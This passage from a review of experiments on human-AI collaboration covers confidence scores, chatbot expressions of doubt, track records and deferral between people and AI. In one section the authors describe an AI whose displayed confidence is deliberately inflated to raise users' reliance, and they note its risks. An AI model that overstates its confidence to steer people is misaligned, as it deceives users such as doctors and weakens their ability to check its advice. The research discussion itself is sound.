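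*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people did better when the AI exaggerated its confidence. People judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic or how much somebody earned. They marked their answer on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could then move their own. The AI's answer was actually the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was exaggerated.

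In the first round, with honest scores, people moved their answers only about half the time. This was too little, because they were right between 64% and 73% of the time before the advice, depending on the task, and would have gained by following the AI more. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train a model that predicts whether a person will react to advice and by how much. They then looked for the distortion that would make people's final answers as accurate as possible, according to the model. If c is the AI's real confidence in its answer and d is the confidence on display, the distortion is:

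log(d / (1 − d)) = α × log(c / (1 − c)) + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's real confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, real confidence of 50% appears as 73%, 60% as 80% and 90% as 96%. Only the displayed confidence changes, not the AI's answer. With the distorted scores, new participants gave more accurate final answers and were more confident in them.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose overconfident AI made people less accurate. The most likely explanation is that the AI's lead over the people it advised differed between the studies. In Li and colleagues' city experiment, the AI led by five points, so persuading people to follow it more made them accept errors they could have caught. Vodrahalli and colleagues' AI led by seven to 16 points, and people were ignoring much of its advice. Another possible reason, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theory of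 human-aligned confidence, is that people can find calibrated scores hard to combine sensibly with their own judgement.

The benefit may also not last. People in this experiment never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover the exaggeration. Li and Steyvers's participants needed only 50 rounds of feedback to recognize inflated scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. A hospital that tried it would be giving its doctors false numbers and relying on the AI to remain better than the doctors on every kind of case.

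### People's confidence in themselves

People have to compare the AI's confidence with their own to decide when to follow it. If they misjudge their own chances of being right, they can make the wrong choice even when the AI's confidence score is perfectly accurate. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?* using the same task as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which people guessed incomes from census data.

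Half of their first study, which had 94 participants, repeated a familiar comparison. People who saw the AI's well-calibrated confidence accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its predictions, but they rejected more right ones, and their accuracy was no better. The study also found, for the first time, that people whose confidence in their own answers was a poorer match for their accuracy tended to accept more wrong advice and reject more right advice.

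In a second study, 241 people guessed incomes without an AI while the researchers tried three ways of improving their self-knowledge:

- **Thinking the opposite:** before stating their confidence, people had to name features of the case that pointed to the other answer and a likely reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting:** people could stake up to ten coins on each answer.
- **Feedback:** people first practised on 20 cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too sure or not sure enough. They also saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.

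Thinking the opposite, betting and feedback all made people more accurate than a control group. Thinking the opposite and feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting didn't do so significantly. People found thinking the opposite the most tiring. The control group's confidence matched their accuracy least, yet they were more satisfied with their self-knowledge than the thinking-the-opposite and feedback groups.

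The third study again included the AI and displayed its confidence. It compared 57 people who had received feedback with 60 who hadn't. When people with feedback disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether it was theirs or the AI's. They rejected less of the correct advice and were more accurate than the others, with an average final accuracy above the AI's 75%. But they accepted just as much wrong advice.

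Much of this improvement came from practice, not from better use of the AI's scores. The feedback group had worked through 20 extra cases with the right answers, and they were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. Seeing the AI's answers didn't significantly improve their accuracy. To measure the effect of self-knowledge, the researchers would have needed to give the other group the same 20 cases and answers without the information about confidence.

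When the AI was confident but wrong, or doubtful but right, people who had received feedback made more errors than people who hadn't. They were following whichever party was more confident, which in those cases was the wrong one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that this rule can fail even when both parties are perfectly calibrated. It worked well enough overall here because the AI was usually confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong.

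### Percentages, words and lists

People may also go wrong because they don't read a percentage as its designer intended. Prospect theory, the account of risky choices by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One standard formula for this is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and γ measures the distortion. With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, people act on 90% as if it were about 79% and on 10% as if it were about 17%.

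In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for how people perceive probabilities by displaying more extreme numbers, so that an 80% chance might appear as about 90%. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve an application. Different groups saw the AI's raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities, or either of these with the correction applied.

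Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's ratings followed the AI's predictions. In both experiments, adding the correction to calibration made the ratings follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did. People rated their trust in the AI about the same under every method, except for a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes.

The weak effect of calibration isn't surprising, because the raw probabilities were already fairly good. Their average error was about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans, and calibration cut both to below one. A badly overconfident AI would have been a stronger test. Following the predictions closely also doesn't guarantee good decisions. There is no right answer to whether someone should cancel a picnic over a 30% chance of rain, and Nizri and colleagues didn't report whether the correction led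 to better loans. Like the distortion Vodrahalli and colleagues used, the correction makes an AI more influential, which is useful only if people were giving the AI too little weight.

Designers can express confidence as frequencies or words instead of percentages. Frequencies, such as the times out of ten that Zhang and colleagues used, at least make clear what the number is a proportion of. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because people, including researchers, disagree about what a percentage means. One earlier study had counted 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But "highly confident" is just as open to interpretation, and three levels carry less information than a hundred. Each of these experiments used a single format, so they can't show which works best.

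A prediction set expresses uncertainty as a list of possible answers. The AI lists every answer whose probability is above a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, a designer takes past cases with known answers and finds the highest value at which the list would still have included the right answer in, say, 90% of them. If the cut-off is 10% and a skin-disease model gives eczema 70%, psoriasis 20% and ringworm 6%, the doctor sees "eczema or psoriasis". If the model gives eczema 97%, she sees only "eczema". A longer list indicates more uncertainty, and the doctor doesn't have to interpret a probability.

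The 90% guarantee holds on average over cases like those the designer used. The lists could still meet it if they contained the right answer 98% of the time for common conditions and only 60% for rare ones. They are also of little use for yes-or-no questions, because a doctor who sees both answers listed learns only that the AI is unsure.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which people saw an AI's lists of possible answers. People whose lists grew and shrank with the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than people whose lists had a fixed length. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage must have come from adjusting the length to each case.

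### Language models that express doubt

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence score, so they judge its confidence from its prose, which tends to be fluent whether or not the answer is right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. Readers overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

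In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affect people's decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot, that were right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw no expressions of uncertainty. For another, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the last, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems". All participants could search the web.

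| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(The agreement figure for people without AI shows how often they reached the same answer by themselves.)

First-person wording such as "I'm not sure" made people significantly more accurate, while impersonal wording had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People were more likely to blame the AI's limits when it used the first person, and to blame a hard question or conflicting sources when it didn't. The first-person wording also made them less willing to use the assistant again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid that wording.

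The group without AI still had the highest accuracy. People without AI searched the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never expressed doubt. When the AI was wrong, that group answered only 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for people without AI. These results apply more to an assistant that is wrong half the time than to assistants in general, but they show how readily people stop checking once they have an answer.

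Kim and colleagues attached the phrases at random, so the phrases gave no information about which answers were wrong. In the "I'm not sure" group, people corrected 52.0% of the AI's wrong answers when the phrase appeared and 43.6% when it didn't. When the AI was right, the phrase lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Because the AI was wrong half the time, the 8.4-point gain on wrong answers outweighed the 3.0-point loss on right ones.

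On the same figures, expressing doubt at random stops improving users' accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal phrases, which lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, the limit is about 57%. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions. If they are close, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would make its users about two percentage points less accurate on the answers where it expressed doubt at random. To help them, it would have to say "I'm not sure" mostly when it is wrong.

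## Experiments on showing an AI's track record

Unlike a confidence score or a chatbot's "I'm not sure", which come from the AI itself, a track record comes from past results, so an AI can't inflate it by being overconfident. Designers can state the AI's accuracy overall or for similar cases. They can also reveal the right answer after each decision, so that people build up their own record of how often the AI is right.

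Overall accuracy gives a radiologist the same number for every scan, so it can't tell her which ones to question. Suppose that she and the AI disagree on whether some scans show a tumour, and that she switches to its answer in a share s of those cases. If she has no clue about which of these answers are right, then on average:

relative AI reliance = s

relative self-reliance = 1 − s

She may raise s if the AI's stated accuracy is high, but she will then accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. The two measures always add up to 1, so they can't both be high. She may still become more accurate, because a good AI will usually be right when it disagrees with her.

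### Overall accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach gave 1,994 people information about 40 speed dates and asked them to predict whether one dater wanted to see the other again. People answered, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Some read nothing about the AI's accuracy, and others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. The AI's predictions were identical in every group, so any difference between groups had to come from the stated accuracy.

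People who read that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest, but stated accuracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the AI's answer. Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% had much the same effect as no figure.

After 20 dates, everyone saw how many they and the AI had got right. The AI's score was always 80%, and only 68 people had matched it. From then on, stated accuracy accounted for just 1.4% of the variation in switching. People in every group agreed with the AI more than before, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. They seem to have compared the AI's score with their own, as the routing rule calls for, rather than with its stated accuracy.

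People also gave a lot of weight to a short record. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the AI got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Everybody then saw the same predictions for the next 20, and those who had seen the AI do better on the first 20 followed these predictions more often. But an AI that is right 80% of the time can easily get anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 cases right by chance. So one user might see 60% accuracy and another 95%, and they would then treat the same AI very differently.

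In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people approved or rejected ten loan applications with advice from an AI, and some were told that the AI was 75% accurate. Its advice was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot study, people working alone were right only 43% of the time, so participants had good reason to follow the AI. But those who saw the stated accuracy relied on the AI about as much as those who didn't, and the two groups were right 55% and 54% of the time. This fits the earlier results, in which only much higher stated accuracies made a difference.

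A third group also read an analogy, for example that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains. Their accuracy was lower, at 48%. One participant wrote that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time. Others said the percentage had already been clear, so confusion about its meaning probably wasn't the main problem. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill at judging loans. They didn't measure this directly, but it would explain why people in the dating experiment followed the AI more after seeing their own score beside the AI's.

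### Overall accuracy alongside confidence

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the dating task to study how people respond to several performance figures at once. Their 1,224 participants saw an AI with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, which then got 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates right. Its confidence scores were all either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%. For the last 20 dates, everyone saw the same predictions, 16 of which were right. The table shows how many standard deviations each difference between groups changed people's responses to these predictions.

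| Comparison | Belief that the AI was right | Switching to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | No reliable effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

High confidence scores made people think the AI was more likely to be right, but didn't reliably make them follow it. The accuracy they had seen for themselves affected their decisions by far the most. This was a disadvantage for people who had seen the AI do badly. They followed it less on the last 20 dates, even though it was now right 80% of the time and people's own first answers only 63%.

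Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment doesn't show that people ignore confidence when deciding which particular answer to doubt, because it compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only low ones. The scores therefore worked more like another claim about the AI's general quality, and people had better evidence about that from the first 20 dates. These results can be reconciled with the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which each person saw scores that varied between cases and people switched to the AI more often when its confidence was high.

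### Accuracy on a described group of cases

A developer who knows where an AI tends to fail can warn users about those cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 people. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw the answers of a simulated AI, and some saw both those answers and a message about the AI's accuracy on certain groups of cases. One message said that the AI was 20% accurate on cases of that type.

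Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other. In the review task, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker.

The messages seem to have helped in two ways. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the message avoided this, since they could already tell the two species apart and only needed a reason to trust their own judgment. On the reviews, people seem to have followed the AI more on the ordinary cases, where the lack of a warning was a sign that it was probably right. The messages didn't improve accuracy on the weak groups.

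On the birds and the reviews, people who saw the messages were significantly more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they achieved complementary performance. But on neither task were they significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. On the satellite images, neither the AI nor the messages significantly changed overall accuracy. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, and the AI was right only 73% of the time. On all three tasks, Cabrera and colleagues found no significant change in how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

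The review task also shows how hard it can be to act on a warning. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right on only 20% of a group of reviews, the opposite answer is right on the other 80%. Someone who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 reviews right. Always following the AI would have got 22 right, and the average participant did worse than that even with the messages. A message such as "the opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this" might have worked better.

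Describing an AI's known weakness can help until developers are able to fix it. Cabrera and colleagues argue that a fix may require expensive new data, and that changing a model to correct one failure can cause others. Whenever the model changes, however, someone has to measure its accuracy on each group again to keep the description correct.

### Accuracy for similar people

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups by hand, and most cases had no message. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) attached a local track record to every case. Their AI, a random forest, predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. A random forest takes the most common answer from many decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups using a series of questions, such as how many hours a week someone works.

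The researchers took the data they had used to train the forest and replaced each person's income with a label showing whether the forest had predicted it correctly. After balancing the numbers of right and wrong predictions, they trained a single decision tree to predict this label. The tree's questions separated people whose incomes the forest tended to predict correctly from those whose incomes it tended to get wrong. For a new person, the software follows these questions to the matching group and displays the percentage of that group whose incomes the forest predicted correctly, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

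The method gives only a rough guide. The tree predicted whether the forest would be right with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing on an even mix of right and wrong predictions. The tree also learned from people in the forest's training data. The forest was correct for 90% of those people but only 80% of new ones, and its mistakes on new people may follow a different pattern.

In the experiment, 272 people each judged 40 incomes with an AI that was right on 32 of them. After every decision, they learned whether they had been right.

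| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and local accuracy | 81.5% |

People who saw confidence scores or local accuracy did significantly better than people without AI, and on average slightly better than the AI alone. But the researchers recruited the group without AI separately, and a comparison with that group mixes the effect of the AI's answer with the effect of the extra information. It is more informative to compare the people who saw the extra information with those who saw only the AI's answer. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for each of these differences, so the 3.5-point lead for confidence scores is of borderline significance, and the 2.5-point lead for local accuracy could easily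 be due to chance.

Behzad and colleagues also examined when people followed the AI. They chose its errors so that half had scores above 80%, which made the AI look reliable, and half had scores below 80%. The next table compares the odds that people followed the AI with the odds for people who saw only its answer. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, high score | AI wrong, low score |
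|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Confidence score | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Local accuracy | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed it by about a third, whether it was right or wrong, though only the increase for right answers was statistically significant. This is expected because overall accuracy is the same for every answer. Confidence scores and local accuracy made people more selective, so they followed more right answers and fewer wrong answers with low scores.

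But they also accepted more of the errors that had high scores. If someone would otherwise accept 80% of these errors, the odds in the table imply that they would accept about 88% with local accuracy and 92% with confidence scores. The difference between the two displays wasn't significant for either type of error, so Behzad and colleagues' suggestion that local accuracy calibrates trust slightly better is only weakly supported.

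### How the results reached clinicians

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, present results from "a controlled study of 272 participants" to medical readers. This is almost certainly the same experiment as in the earlier paper, since the number of participants and the five conditions match and four of the five authors wrote both papers. The participants were therefore lay people guessing incomes, not doctors.

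According to the article's abstract, stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing its accuracy on similar past cases (local accuracy) did, and was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 figures support the claim about overall accuracy but contradict the one about confident errors. On those errors, showing local accuracy made people more likely to follow the AI than showing only its answer. It did less harm than confidence scores, but that difference could be due to chance. Local accuracy helped people reject wrong answers only when the score was low.

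The experiment also couldn't have shown the benefit that Gurney and colleagues describe, because the researchers picked cases in which confidence and local accuracy were either both above 80% or both below it. When the AI was wrong but confident, its local accuracy was high too, so showing that record couldn't have warned anyone. A useful test would include cases where the two disagree, such as an AI that is 95% confident about a type of scan it usually gets wrong. Fregosi and colleagues found with logic puzzles that people readily accept confident errors, so a record that contradicted the confidence score could be valuable, but this experiment gives hospitals no grounds to assume it would be.

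### Feedback after each decision

People can also judge an AI by learning what happened after each piece of advice. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared this feedback with explanations, making it one of the more direct tests of the 2022 proposal. Across two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They judged 12 couples without help, then saw the AI's estimate for each and could revise their own.

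Some people saw no explanation, some saw which facts mattered most to the AI in general, and some saw which mattered most for that couple. Half of each group also learned, after each revised estimate, whether the couple had wanted a second date. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 70%, a final estimate of 55% gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the AI's estimate. A weight above 1 means they went beyond it, and a weight below 0 means they moved away from it.

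Neither type of explanation reliably increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice. Feedback increased it more, and more consistently, but had only a modest effect on accuracy. Ahn and colleagues found that feedback led some people to overshoot the AI's estimate and others to move away from it. People who had followed the AI and then learned that their first estimate was closer to the truth trusted the AI less on later couples and often went against its advice.

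This reaction is understandable but often mistaken, because a single outcome is weak evidence of an estimate's quality. If a perfectly calibrated AI gives ten couples a 70% chance of wanting a second date, about three of them still won't want one. In those cases, someone who had first said 40% will seem to have known better. Li and Steyvers's participants did learn from feedback, but they had far more practice and a much clearer signal.

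The experiment only partly supports the 2022 proposal. Feedback increased people's use of the AI more than explanations did, but the weight of advice measures how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, not whether they did so when it was right. The results also cast some doubt on the continuous feedback that Zerilli and his co-authors favoured. After seeing a summary of 20 cases, nearly everyone in Yin and colleagues' first experiment had reason to follow the AI more, and on average they did. Feedback on one couple at a time gave people repeated reasons to change their minds. A running total of the person's and the AI's results might combine the advantages of both, since it would stay up to date without giving the latest case so much weight.

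## Experiments on dividing tasks between people and AI

When work is divided between people and AI, people no longer make some of the decisions about when to follow the AI. Psychologists tested this decades ago in flight simulations, where control of a whole task passed between the operator and the machine, an approach known as adaptive automation. Experiments with modern AI more often divide the work case by case, and the results depend heavily on who divides it.

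### Handing a task back to the operator

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether adaptive automation could make people better at noticing failures. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine readings. They also had to notice when that system failed.

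One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, people took it over only if they had been missing too many failures. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. Every group caught few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After automation resumed following the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more.

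*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) takes this result as evidence that operators benefit from staying aware of a task even after a machine takes it over. On this view, ten minutes of manual work reminds people how the engines normally behave and what a failure looks like. But the control groups never got the engine task back, so extra practice could also explain the improvement. Which explanation is right matters in a workplace, because employers could provide practice once, during training, but would need to refresh awareness regularly.

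A hospital could copy the design by having radiologists read some scans without AI every day, but it couldn't assume the same benefit. The operators were watching for a machine to break down, while a radiologist has to judge whether a particular piece of advice is right. Experiments that assign individual cases to people or modern AI don't test whether a period of unaided work makes people better at catching bad advice.

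Control can also pass from the person to the automation. Parasuraman (2009) describes a system that measured how well each operator noticed changes on a display and used that measure to determine when to switch on automatic target recognition in a drone task.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. On average, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with fixed automation or manual control, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.60. It also reduced the workload people reported by about 0.50 standard deviations. Trust rose by about 0.40, but this is weak evidence about calibration because Johnson combined trust questionnaires with measures of appropriate reliance. The averages also mix comparisons with fixed automation and with manual control, so they don't isolate the effect of adaptive switching.

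Johnson found the largest benefits when systems switched in response to the operator's state, such as high workload, and the smallest and least consistent benefits when they switched because performance had dropped. Operators can find performance-based switching surprising or annoying, particularly if they think they could have recovered from a small error. The 1996 experiment used a drop in performance as a trigger and still got good results, perhaps because the switch gave people more to do instead of taking work away.

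### Whether the person or the AI delegates

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared people delegating to AI with AI delegating to people. They recruited 449 people online to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each photograph and five cents for every correct answer. Some participants worked alone. Others could delegate a photograph to an image classifier, whose answer then counted as theirs. They knew the classifier's overall accuracy but never saw its answers.

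| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate didn't make people significantly more accurate. Someone who had delegated every photograph would have got 77 right, three more than the average person in that group. When the AI did the delegating, the combination was much more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Its accuracy came close to the maximum of about 90%, which would require choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it.

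Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87.0%, however, from the answers of people who had classified all 100 photographs without knowing that an AI was involved. They then paired each person with the AI and used the AI's answer if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, they used the person's answer. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

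When the researchers blurred the photographs, the AI's accuracy fell sharply, to 54%. People alone were right 48% of the time, and the best version of the rule did better than either, at about 63%. The AI's confidence still helped to identify the photographs it should pass on to people.

To find out why people delegated badly, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 participants, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. A second group received advice to delegate every photograph they had rated below 4. For a third group, software applied this rule.

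| Group | Share delegated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The rule more than doubled how much people delegated, but even enforcing it raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, to about the level of the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to poor metaknowledge, meaning that people judged their own knowledge poorly. Participants' certainty partly reflected their accuracy. In the free-choice group, people were right on 87% of the photographs they kept and rated 4 for certainty, and on 43% of those they kept and rated 1. But among the harder photographs, which fewer than 70% of people got right, certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty.

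The photographs that people found hard were probably hard for the AI too, which limits how much it could help with them, so poor self-knowledge may not be the whole explanation. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those they passed to it, well below its usual 77%. The AI's true accuracy on those photographs could be higher, because the researchers suspect that some people in this group exaggerated their certainty to avoid losing photographs to the AI.

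Fügener and colleagues also conclude that people weren't reluctant to use the AI, because they delegated more when they felt less certain and followed the rule when they learned it. Their third experiment makes this harder to accept. After every photograph, 141 people saw their answer, the AI's answer and the right one. Their overall accuracy was only 54%, so they had plenty of evidence that the AI was better. Yet they delegated 12% of the photographs, as few as people who got no feedback. Some may not have been paying much attention, but others seem to have preferred their own answers despite this feedback.

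### Working on the cases an AI has picked

In a real deferral system, people would see only the cases the AI had passed to them, and they might know it. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of both conditions with 196 participants. They trained an AI to classify distorted images and to estimate how likely a person was to classify each one correctly. As in learning to defer, the AI delegated an image when the person's estimated chance of being right was higher than its own. One group classified delegated images and knew the AI had delegated them, a second classified delegated images without knowing this, and a third classified images drawn at random.

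Both groups with delegated images were more accurate and more satisfied with the task than the group with random ones. When Hemmer and colleagues combined people's answers with the AI's answers to the remaining images, the team beat both the people and the AI working alone. Knowing about the delegation made no difference to accuracy or satisfaction. People with delegated images were also more confident in their ability to do the task, and the researchers attribute the gains in accuracy and satisfaction to this confidence, based on a statistical analysis.

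A simpler explanation is that the AI gave people images they were good at. Removing the images people would have got wrong raises their accuracy, and easier work may also be more enjoyable and build confidence. Hemmer and colleagues accept part of this explanation, concluding that the change in the task itself produced the benefits. The experiment therefore shows that people can do well on the cases a good router gives them, but not that delegation improves their judgement on any given image.

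The result also depends on a router that takes the person's abilities into account, not just the AI's confidence.

### What to tell people about a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues studied a simpler router that used only the AI's confidence in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). Conservationists use cameras that take a picture when something moves, but about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The researchers' AI sorted the pictures and deferred the 1% it was least sure about. It was right on 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the pictures it kept.

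The researchers showed 198 people 80 deferred pictures, half of which the AI had classified correctly, and asked whether there was an animal in each. Participants knew that an AI was helping with the sorting and that it could defer. Each person saw 20 pictures with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, 20 with both and 20 with neither. The table shows how often people were right. (The figures in the last column follow from the published averages.)

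| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | 56.4% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | 58.9% |

People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but couldn't see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message as a sign that a picture was difficult and looked harder, though the researchers didn't record how long people spent on each picture. The message may also have worked by contrast, because participants weren't told that all 80 pictures were deferred and could assume the AI had found the pictures without a message easy. Someone who received only deferred pictures would see the message every time and might soon stop noticing it.

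Showing the AI's guess on its own raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people already agreed with the AI. Without seeing its guess, people gave the same answer on 70% of the pictures it got right and 45% of those it got wrong, so wrong guesses could change more answers. On these figures, showing a guess helps only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time. When an AI defers because it is unsure, its accuracy will often be below that, which is a good reason to hide its guess.

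The message made little difference to the system as a whole. The researchers estimate that the AI would defer about 1,000 of more than 100,000 pictures a month, so a gain of 3.5 percentage points would correct about 35 of them. The bigger benefit is the time saved, since people would spend at most three hours a month on deferred pictures instead of about 300 hours on all of them.

Telling people that the AI is deferring to them can also backfire. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who could have any combination of three illnesses. When the AI would have been wrong about an illness, one group saw "the model defers to you" instead of its prediction. These clinicians failed to treat 42% of the illnesses that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They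 seem to have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the illness, even though they had all confirmed that it didn't mean that. The animal pictures involved only one question, so a deferral couldn't make one answer look less likely than the others in the same way.

### Recent experiments on delegation

People may delegate better when they decide about an AI as a whole instead of one case at a time. In a quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues, an AI teammate could answer some questions without consulting anyone. Each team got only one attempt at these questions and lost points for a wrong answer given before the question ended. Teams could "mute" an AI, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI after it interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer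 was Christ.

The players generally muted sensibly, doing so less when an AI had recently been accurate and more on topics where the AIs were weak. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by never muting, and that together the teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time, often after the AI had already lost them points. The players had watched their AIs succeed or fail on many questions, so they had better evidence than Fügener's participants, who had to judge their own chances on single photographs.

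People can also carry their opinion of an AI from one kind of work to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used the same assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. For each item, they either accepted the assistant's output or did the work themselves. The researchers had scripted the outputs to fix the assistant's accuracy on each task.

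People who ended one task with a ten-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate three or four points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Within a task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose someone expects an AI to be 70% accurate, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen it get seven of ten items right. If it gets only two of the next ten right, their estimate should fall to 45%, because the AI has been right on nine of 20. A person who moved half as far would expect 57.5%.

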